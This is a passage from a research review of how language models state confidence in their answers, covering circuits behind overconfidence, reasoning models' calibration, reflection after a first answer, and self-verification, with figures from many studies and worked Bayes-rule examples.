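If the information is present, something must keep it out of the rating or outweigh it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts responsible in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions the model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced its answer with the correct one, and traced which connections carried the resulting fall in confidence. Such a set of connected parts is called a circuit. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

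Zhao and colleagues tested whether the circuit raises confidence in false answers specifically by also substituting other answers in Qwen. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had called him an architect, but he was a politician.

| Answer put in place of the model's own | Example | Mean change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
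| The true answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The true answer lowered confidence about as much as "board game" did. The circuit responds to whether an answer is the model's own and hardly at all to whether it is true.

This result covers only part of the models' behavior, because Zhao and colleagues kept the wrong answers for which the truth sharply lowered confidence and set aside those for which it raised confidence. In the cases they set aside, the same method found a circuit that shared none of its ten most important parts with the first circuit. The models may therefore contain some machinery that favors true answers as well as the machinery that favors their own.

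Turning down ten parts of the circuit that inflates confidence cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020. A standard recalibration rule did better, at 0.008. The researchers don't report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement could therefore be a uniform drop in confidence, as expected if the circuit raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

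### Correctness or commitment

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The interventions on Gemma show where a stated confidence comes from. The two probes show that information about accuracy can lie elsewhere, and they measure a rating given before the model has produced an answer. Both findings can be true of one model, since a signal can control the rating without tracking accuracy very well.

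Researchers still disagree about what the estimate at the line break represents. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) partly revises the earlier answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was about as large in the four reasoning models as in the other four.

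For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran then removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). If the same holds for Gemma on trivia, the extra 38% of variation at the line break mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. This isn't certain, because the two studies used different question formats.

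Activations in the newer Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. Just after the answer, before the model was shown the choice, a probe predicted what it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before any answer, the probe for the choice reached only 0.68, so most of the signal that predicts the choice forms after the model has answered.

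A model's readiness to commit to an answer carries some information about whether the answer is right. Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every set of questions. In the reasoning models, stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the available token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. So stated confidence reflects some evidence about correctness, but mostly readiness to commit.

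### What is left for reflection to do

If a request for a rating mostly retrieves an estimate the model already has, asking again should add little, though the second rating may express that estimate better than the first. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63, so the prompt's arrangement affects how much of the estimate the rating conveys. In the verify-then-correct experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, activations at the line break predicted Gemma's later verdicts on its answers better than its stated confidence did.

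Reflection could do more by producing new evidence, as in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional case. A model that has named Monroe as the third president might list the presidents in order and write "Washington, Adams, Jefferson", which would give it a new reason to doubt its answer. How much this helps depends on whether the new evidence can differ from the old. A list drawn from the same faulty association would put Monroe third again and give the model no reason for doubt.

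If stated confidence largely follows readiness to commit, a review could also raise the rating without recovering or finding out anything. A few fluent sentences in defense of Monroe could do this by making the model more committed to its answer. None of the experiments on activations tested this directly, but their results give reason to expect it.

It is unknown how far these findings extend to the strongest current models. Interventions require access to activations, so researchers have run them on open models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, mostly on short factual answers and mostly with the chain of thought switched off. A long proof or program can go wrong in many places, and the activations at one line break at the end may not encode an estimate for all of them. Kumaran's behavioral tests cover larger models and much harder questions, but they show only what the ratings predict. Changing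 a rating by altering an activation also doesn't show that a model can notice its own state. Experiments with injected concepts try to test that ability.

Magistral's information about confidence grew as it reasoned, so a long chain of thought may change the confidence estimate itself before anyone asks for a rating.

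## Reflection during the model's own reasoning

A reasoning model does most of its reflecting in its chain of thought, before it states any confidence. If that reflection produces new evidence, the model's final confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated without reflection.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason this way, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two of short factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA), and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice sets (SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro). Every model had the same instructions, which were to work out an answer, assess its confidence in it, and choose one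 of ten phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

The researchers report that the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. If expected calibration error (ECE) is included, the full results contain a fourth exception, which lowers the count to 32. The main tables also give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, on all six sets. This looks like a copying error, and it puts at least six comparisons in doubt.

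The remaining results still favor the reasoning models, and one of them shows that better confidence isn't just a by-product of getting more answers right. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% of the questions right, compared with 64% for its counterpart, GLM-4. Its confidence was still better, with a lower ECE (0.209, compared with 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721, compared with 0.643).

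The improvement in ECE depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. When they asked for a plain number instead of one of the ten phrases, GLM-Z1 had a worse ECE than GLM-4 on the same set (0.306 compared with 0.217) but still had a better AUROC (0.784 compared with 0.702). All four reasoning models tested with plain numbers had a higher AUROC than their non-reasoning counterparts on both factual sets, by 0.05 to 0.15, but three had a worse ECE on NonambigQA. In these tests, reasoning improved the ranking of answers more dependably than it improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

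Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because the same parameters can run with the chain of thought on or off, so differences in training can't explain a gap between the two modes. The researchers also tested it with phrases that had no numbers attached, and those results are separate from the duplicated ones. On NonambigQA, Qwen3's accuracy was 51.0% without thinking and 51.6% with it, while its ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.246 and its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.710.

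R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, improved less clearly. On TriviaQA its ECE was far lower than its counterpart's (0.042 compared with 0.129), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 compared with 0.769), and it dropped to 0.767 with the random sampling that the model's developers recommend. Most of its advantage with the ten phrases was in calibration, which a fixed correction might have improved as much with less compute.

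The three exceptions that the researchers acknowledge all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, for example, GLM-4 had a higher AUROC than GLM-Z1 (0.681 compared with 0.633), although GLM-Z1 had the better Brier score (0.216 compared with 0.256). The researchers attribute this to the cue that ordinary models get from the list of options. The exceptions are therefore weak evidence about open-ended questions.

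*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a later preregistered study, compared five reasoning models with six chat models, all commercial. In one of its tests, LifeEval, the model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which that person will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables supply the real probability. The reasoning and chat models guessed about equally well, scoring 54.2% and 52.8% respectively, but the average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

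The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence better as questions got harder. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. But the chat group included small and older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, and every model was prompted to reason step by step. A model can also estimate the probabilities in LifeEval from general knowledge about lifespans, which is different from noticing a mistake in an answer.

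### Which parts of the chain improve confidence

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut chains of thought at every tenth of their length and had the model answer immediately. They used the factual datasets, where accuracy hardly changes as the chain gets longer. In the reasoning models, calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily along the chain. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no chain.

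In one of their examples, the model's confidence follows the evidence in its reasoning even though its answer never changes. The researchers ask R1-Distill-Qwen which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, and it answers Cleisthenes wherever they stop its reasoning. Its confidence rises when it writes that Cleisthenes created the council, falls when it turns to Pericles, who came later, and rises again when it rejects Pericles as the answer.

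The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains and gave the shortened versions back to the model. In one version, they cut the passage where the model assessed its own confidence. In another, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 remove hedging phrases such as "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed everything that didn't directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking.

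| Chain given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

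Reasoning explicitly about confidence helped only a little. Removing it lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 and had almost no consistent effect on ECE. Most of the information the model uses to estimate its confidence seems to come from reasoning about the question itself.

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most, and the researchers conclude that this material matters most. Its effect on discrimination is less clear. GPT-4.1 received only the part of each chain before the confidence assessment, so the second row of the table is probably the fairer baseline. Compared with that row, removing the alternatives lowered AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA but raised it by 0.010 on NonambigQA, while ECE rose by 0.10 and 0.15 respectively. The alternatives and backtracking may therefore have mainly kept the model's confidence down. Without them, the model read only the case for its answer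 and became more confident in it, whether or not it was right.

Removing hedging phrases made the model more overconfident, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. It gave almost every TriviaQA answer either 95%, usually when it was right, or 65%, usually when it was wrong. The hedges seem to have lowered its confidence without doing much to identify its mistakes. GPT-4.1, which made the edits, may also have added some of its own knowledge, for instance by making a doubtful sentence firmer more often when it was true. The researchers checked 100 of these edits by hand and accepted 91.

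Ordinary models can get some of the benefit from examples of a reasoning model's work. The researchers showed three such models examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before asking a question. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The baseline was a prompt split over two turns, which worked poorly for some models. With the original single prompt, Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.720 on NonambigQA, higher than the 0.696 it reached after seeing the examples.

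When the researchers added "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's chain of thought to make it reflect further, its Brier score on NonambigQA did not consistently improve. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than its length.

### More thinking on the same question

Mei and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort, settings that let the user choose how long the model reasons. This experiment changed the length of the original reasoning, whereas another of their tests had a second instance review a finished trace.

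More thinking improved calibration where it also raised accuracy substantially. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, averaged over the two models. On StrategyQA, which the models already found fairly easy, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more. Longer thinking may have made the models surer of their guesses without helping them recall the missing facts.

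Mei and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero in every confidence bin, so the formula for ECE becomes

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |0 − conf_m| = average confidence

This figure rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort, so the models became more confident in answers that were wrong every time. This fits the definition of entrenchment.

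The result doesn't show that the models' confidence became less useful, because Mei and colleagues don't give the matching figure for questions the models got right at every level of reasoning. o3-mini's confidence rose by 7 points on questions the models got wrong at every level. If it also rose by 7 points on the questions they got right, the change was a uniform shift, and if it rose by 10, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened. Counting only questions the models got wrong at every level also leaves out every mistake that more thinking corrected.

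The models that Mei and colleagues tested came out between December 2024 and February 2025, and those that Yoon and colleagues tested are of a similar age. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, asking them to forecast numbers by giving a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Higher effort generally improved the ranges, but only modestly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and minimally for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.1, extra thinking tended to narrow the ranges without necessarily making them contain the true value more often. A narrower range looks more informative, so extra thinking can make a forecast more persuasive without making it more reliable.

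*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that extra reasoning doesn't always help. It describes a worse result from earlier work by Lacombe and colleagues, in which accuracy fell sharply with larger reasoning budgets while confidence stayed high.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a way that reasoning could make a model overconfident. The model settles on a guess in its first few words, each later sentence tends to agree with what came before, and the model treats the growing agreement as evidence. Their experiment gives this little support. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every level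 of reasoning. These two results can't both be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from autumn 2025, and *QuantSightBench* measured ranges of numbers, not confidence in a single answer. It is still unclear how reasoning effort affects the stated confidence of the strongest current models.

### What happens after the first answer

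The experiments so far treat a chain of thought as a whole, including the work that leads to the first answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated everything after the first candidate answer, which they counted as reflection. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line where a solution reached a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

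More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer they began with, or with another correct one. Corrections of wrong answers usually made up less than 2% of reflections. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Reflection looks almost useless in these figures partly because the first answer was often right, which left nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. The definition of reflection also excludes any backtracking before the first candidate answer, although that backtracking may catch many mistakes.

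Training on reflection seems to help mostly by improving a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on versions of solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Including more examples of successful corrections in the training data didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1.

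Kang and colleagues found that models checked their answers more on easier problems than on harder ones, the reverse of what a careful solver would do. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *The First Impression Problem*. They forced three reasoning models to answer each question 64 times without thinking, to estimate each model's first impression, and then let the models think normally. The reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions on which the first impression differed more from the final answer.

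Dang and colleagues tested the cause by deleting the question from the model's input as soon as the model reached an answer. The model could still read its own working but not the question that had prompted its first impression. It did much less checking, which cut 31% to 53% of the reasoning that would have followed. Accuracy changed little. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem.

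When a model's reasoned answer differs from its first impression, the disagreement is only sometimes a good reason to doubt the reasoned answer. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's R1 got 3.3% of the problems right without thinking and 76.7% with it, so a disagreement there is almost no evidence against the reasoned answer. On a trivia question, where a quick answer is often right, it could be useful evidence. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), models tended to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning, so a wrong first impression could prolong the checking and lower confidence in a correct answer. Dang and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so this link is a conjecture.

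Other checks seem to happen almost by chance. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied passages that only affirm earlier steps. In one example, the model recounts the ways a set of books fits on a shelf and ends with "Yes, that's correct". When the researchers restarted a model just before such a passage, it sometimes wrote "Wait" and checked its work, and sometimes went straight to its conclusion. The model also gave the opening words of these passages lower probabilities than the opening words of other reflections. The researchers then blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low. Across five models, this shortened the output by 8.4% to 18.7% and left accuracy about the same.

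### How a check can inform confidence without changing the answer

Yoon and colleagues compared confidence with and without a whole chain of thought and found that reasoning improves it. Mei and colleagues compared longer chains with shorter ones and found that reasoning makes models more confident in some of their mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared the first answer in a chain with the last and found that checking rarely changes the answer, but they didn't measure confidence. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

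A check that leaves the answer alone can still be informative, if right answers pass it more often than wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that pass, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right after passing is

P(right | pass) = a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and starts with 80% confidence in each. It then checks its answers, and 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones pass. That means 72 right and 8 wrong answers pass, so confidence in these should rise to 90%. The other 8 right and 12 wrong answers fail, so confidence in those should fall to 40%. If the model keeps every answer, accuracy doesn't change and Kang and colleagues would find no corrections. But the 20 answers with lower confidence now include 12 of the 20 mistakes.

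If wrong answers passed the check as often as right ones, an answer that passed would still have an 80% chance of being right, and any rise in confidence would be unjustified. This is likely to happen when the check repeats the original reasoning.

The example also shows how a useful check could produce the rise in confidence that Mei and colleagues found. Suppose further thinking led the model to correct the 12 wrong answers that failed the check. The 8 that passed would be the only mistakes left, and anyone who looked only at those would see confidence rise from 80% to 90%, even though the check had worked well. This can't be the whole explanation, because on SimpleQA more thinking raised accuracy only slightly but still increased ECE.

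A better experiment would measure confidence in the same answer before and after a check. Researchers could stop each chain at its first candidate answer, ask for a confidence, and let an identical copy continue to the end before asking again. Among the answers that stayed the same, they could then compare the change in confidence for right and wrong answers. They would need to recalibrate both sets of confidences on separate questions, so that a uniform shift would not count as an improvement. A control in which the model only restated its answer at similar length would show whether checking did more than repetition. The points where Liu and colleagues found that a model could plausibly write either "Wait" or a conclusion would suit this experiment well, because the text up to that point is the same with and without the check.

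Both confidences would also have to be measured by the same method. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings but improved that of agreement between repeated answers in all sixteen comparisons. One likely reason token probabilities got worse is that the answer often appears in the chain of thought before the model gives it formally, which makes the final token nearly certain regardless of earlier doubts. Kumaran similarly suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along its chain rather than concentrated in the answer token.

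Existing work comes close to this comparison but doesn't make it. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning chains at fixed fractions of their length, so their early confidences could come before or after the first candidate answer. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning, but treats the first as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question and the second as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right.

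The closest evidence on late checks comes from a test in which Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to finished reasoning chains. It gives some reason to expect that most of the benefit comes before a model settles on its answer. But a model may have run out of useful checks by the time it finishes, even if it still had some when it reached its first candidate answer.

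## Asking the model whether its finished answer is right

A model can also check its answer after finishing it. This self-verification leaves the answer unchanged, so researchers can compare the model's verdict with how confident they would have been in the answer without it.

### Self-verification compared with token probabilities

Self-verification takes an extra call to the model, so it has to beat the confidence that token probabilities already provide. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two in five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers subjects that many people hold false beliefs about.

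The models did not write their answers. Phalod measured how probable each option was as a continuation of the question and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. An option with L tokens, t_1 to t_L, can be scored in two ways:

summed score = Σ_j log p(t_j)

average score = (1/L) Σ_j log p(t_j)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the summed score tends to penalize long options. Dividing by L removes that penalty. Phalod turned the scores into a probability for each option and used the highest probability as the confidence. For self-verification, Phalod measured P(True) for the option with the highest average score.

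The table gives the AUROC of each kind of confidence for four of the models.

| Model | Questions | Average score | Self-verification | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
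| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

This check worked most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge and failed most clearly for TinyLlama on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama usually gave its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones, so the check was worse than chance at telling them apart.

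The apparent size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The average score was barely better than chance, so almost any signal would have improved on it. Compared with the summed score, self-verification gained 0.13 on ARC-Challenge and lost 0.075 on TruthfulQA. Even this comparison is inexact, because the summed score sometimes picks a different option, so the two methods are evaluated on partly different answers.

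Choosing answers by average score also gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of only 60% on ARC-Challenge. Some of the mistakes that the check caught may therefore come from the scoring rule, and the model would never have picked those options after reading all of them. Such mistakes are probably easier to catch than ones the model would make by itself.

The failures have partial explanations too. TinyLlama and R1-Distill got about 28% of ARC-Challenge right, which is close to guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge to check answers with. R1-Distill is a reasoning model, and Phalod's method did not let it reason before giving its verdict. All five models are small and old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. But the method is still in use. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) applied it to ten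 models, varying the languages of the question, the answer and the check.

Self-verification can also rank free-form answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked five open models "Is this answer correct?" and calculated

confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

On TriviaQA, this confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86, but its ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41. Gemma 3 4B had the worst ECE, 0.41, despite an AUROC of 0.775. It got 53% of the questions right, so complete certainty about every answer would have given it an ECE of 0.47, which is not much worse. Similarly, in Phalod's experiment, self-verification greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on ARC-Challenge but raised its ECE from 0.166 to 0.239.

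### Answering only when confident

Ranking matters most when a system may decline to answer. In selective prediction, the system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With a threshold t,

coverage(t) = (answers with confidence ≥ t) / (all questions)

risk(t) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ t) / (answers with confidence ≥ t)

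Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Almost any system can look safer by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their risk at the same coverage.

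Suppose a user will accept errors in up to 10% of the answers given. With the average score, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 0.9% of the ARC-Challenge questions within that limit. The summed score raised this to 33.4%, and self-verification raised it to 46.3%. Most of the improvement was therefore available from the summed score, which doesn't require a second call to the model.

On TruthfulQA, the same user could have answered 0.3% of the questions with self-verification and 11.8% with the summed score. Coverage can be this low even with an AUROC of 0.667, because AUROC counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally, while a cautious user sees only the answers at the top of the ranking. If a few false answers get the highest confidence, no threshold can remove them without removing nearly everything else.

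### Slips and misconceptions

Phalod suggests that a model may detect uncertainty in fragile reasoning but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. If a model writes that 17 × 6 = 112 and then redoes the calculation, it will probably get 102, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. But if the model has learned from many web pages that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the association that produced this answer will also make it look right on review. *Variation in Verification* (2025) draws a related distinction between wrong responses that contradict themselves and those that are consistent. A checker can reject a contradictory response without knowing the right answer.

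Phalod presents this as an interpretation, since ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA differ in many other ways. More direct evidence comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models that read images check their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The models then answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. In 79.0% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the mistake or was compatible with it. Hiding the old answer removes any bias toward agreeing with it, but the models often still misread the image in the same way.

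A narrower check did somewhat better. When the old and new answers disagreed, Jin and colleagues had the model identify the smallest visible difference between them. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. This reversed 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The check therefore gave some information about which answers were wrong, but it left about three quarters of the mistaken acceptances in place.

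In all five models that Xie and colleagues tested, self-verification had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than on GSM8K, even though grade-school mathematics should produce plenty of slips. This counts against the idea that models can check mathematics but not facts. Four of the five models got at least 86% of GSM8K right, so their remaining mistakes may have been unusually hard to see. The models also had to reply in one word, which gave them no chance to redo the calculation.

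In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models reasoned before judging an answer, and checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual recall. A model can check a completed Sudoku row by row even if it could not have solved the puzzle, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Whether the check can turn up evidence that did not go into the answer seems to matter more than the subject of the question.

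### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had a model check its answers and then answer again. Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions in a few words, without reasoning, and rated its confidence in each answer. The researchers later showed it each question and answer again and asked it to judge the answer with a single letter, Y or N. They then showed it the question, the answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

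Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. On the second attempt, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It was much more likely to change a wrong answer it had rejected (97%) than one it had endorsed (27%). But only about a third of the changes to wrong answers produced a right one, and this share was much the same whether Gemma had rejected or endorsed the original.

Some of the 3.7-point gain may come from reasoning rather than from the verdicts. Gemma had to give its original answers without reasoning, but its second answers often included some. It had also just judged more than a third of the wrong answers it changed to be correct, which is hard to explain if the check alone caused the revisions.

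The study also shows that asking Gemma to verify an answer, like asking it for a confidence rating, mostly draws out a judgment it has already formed. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities hardly helped predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.53). Its stated confidence did better, at 0.70, and a probe reading the activation at the line break after the answer reached 0.958. These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right, so correctly predicting that Gemma will endorse a false answer counts as a success.

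Gemma's verdict on its answer still seems to add some information beyond its stated confidence and token probabilities. Those two signals together predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.832, which rose slightly, to 0.865, when the researchers also included whether the answer was right. If correctness helps predict the verdict once the other two signals are known, the verdict should also help predict correctness.

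The same activation was a weaker predictor of which corrections would succeed. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.614, while Gemma's confidence and verdicts were close to chance. Gemma's responses therefore gave almost no indication of whether it could replace a rejected answer with a better one.

### What an endorsement and a rejection are worth

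Gemma's endorsement rates make it possible to calculate how far a user should trust each verdict. Of 1,000 such answers, 755 would be right and 245 wrong. Gemma would endorse about 740 of the right answers and 167 of the wrong ones. It would reject the other 15 right answers and 78 wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right is therefore

after an endorsement: 740 / (740 + 167) = 82%

after a rejection: 15 / (15 + 78) = 16%

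The same calculation can be done with odds, which separate what the verdict contributes from what the user already knew. A likelihood ratio is how often right answers get a verdict divided by how often wrong answers get it. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds before the check = 0.755 / 0.245 = 3.08

after an endorsement: 3.08 × (0.98 / 0.68) = 3.08 × 1.44 = 4.4, or 82%

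after a rejection: 3.08 × (0.02 / 0.32) = 3.08 × 0.0625 = 0.19, or 16%

A rejection from Gemma divides the odds that its answer is right by 16, whereas an endorsement multiplies them by less than 1.5, so an endorsement is barely informative here. The factor of 16 is uncertain because Gemma rejects so few right answers. If the share it rejects, rounded to 2%, were really 1.5% or 2.5%, the probability that a rejected answer is right would be about 13% or 19%.

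This lopsidedness arises because Gemma endorses 91% of its answers. The probabilities after the two verdicts, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original 75.5%, so an endorsement can't change the probability much. A rejection can change it more, but Gemma rejects only 9% of its answers, which catches about a third of the mistakes.

As a way of ranking answers, the one-letter verdict is in fact worse than what came before it. Its AUROC works out to

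½ × (1 + 0.98 − 0.68) = 0.65

On the same questions, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and the token probabilities had 0.76. Part of the problem is that a Y or N leaves out degrees of confidence, which the probability of "Y" would keep. A user who sees only that the model has "checked" its answer doesn't get that information. If the check takes that user from 75% confidence to near certainty, its effect has been mostly persuasive.

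Kumaran and colleagues also report endorsement rates for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on MNLI. In MNLI, a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The MNLI figures cover only the neutral items, because Gemma approved nearly all its answers on the other items.

| Model and task | Right before the check | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed | Right after endorsement | Right after rejection |
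|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 75.5% | 98% | 68% | 82% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 58.5% | 95% | 50% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B, MNLI neutral items | 59.4% | 55% | 34% | 70% | 50% |

Qwen shows the same pattern less strongly. The pattern disappears on MNLI, where Gemma rejected 45% of its right answers, so a rejection lowered the chance that an answer was right by only 9 points, to 50%. Self-doubt is therefore informative when a model seldom doubts its right answers, but not in general. Someone has to measure how often the model does this on questions like the ones it will face.

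The tendency to approve also depends on the answer being judged. On 1,929 of the trivia questions, the researchers had Gemma judge its own answers and three kinds of wrong answer written by another model, all presented as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 59% of its own mistakes, 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. The drop from 59% to 31% may not be favoritism, because the comparison is uneven. Gemma's own mistakes all came from questions it had got wrong, whereas the other model's answers were spread over all the questions, including many that Gemma could answer correctly. Labeling an answer as the model's own does raise its confidence in that answer, but no answer here was labeled that way.

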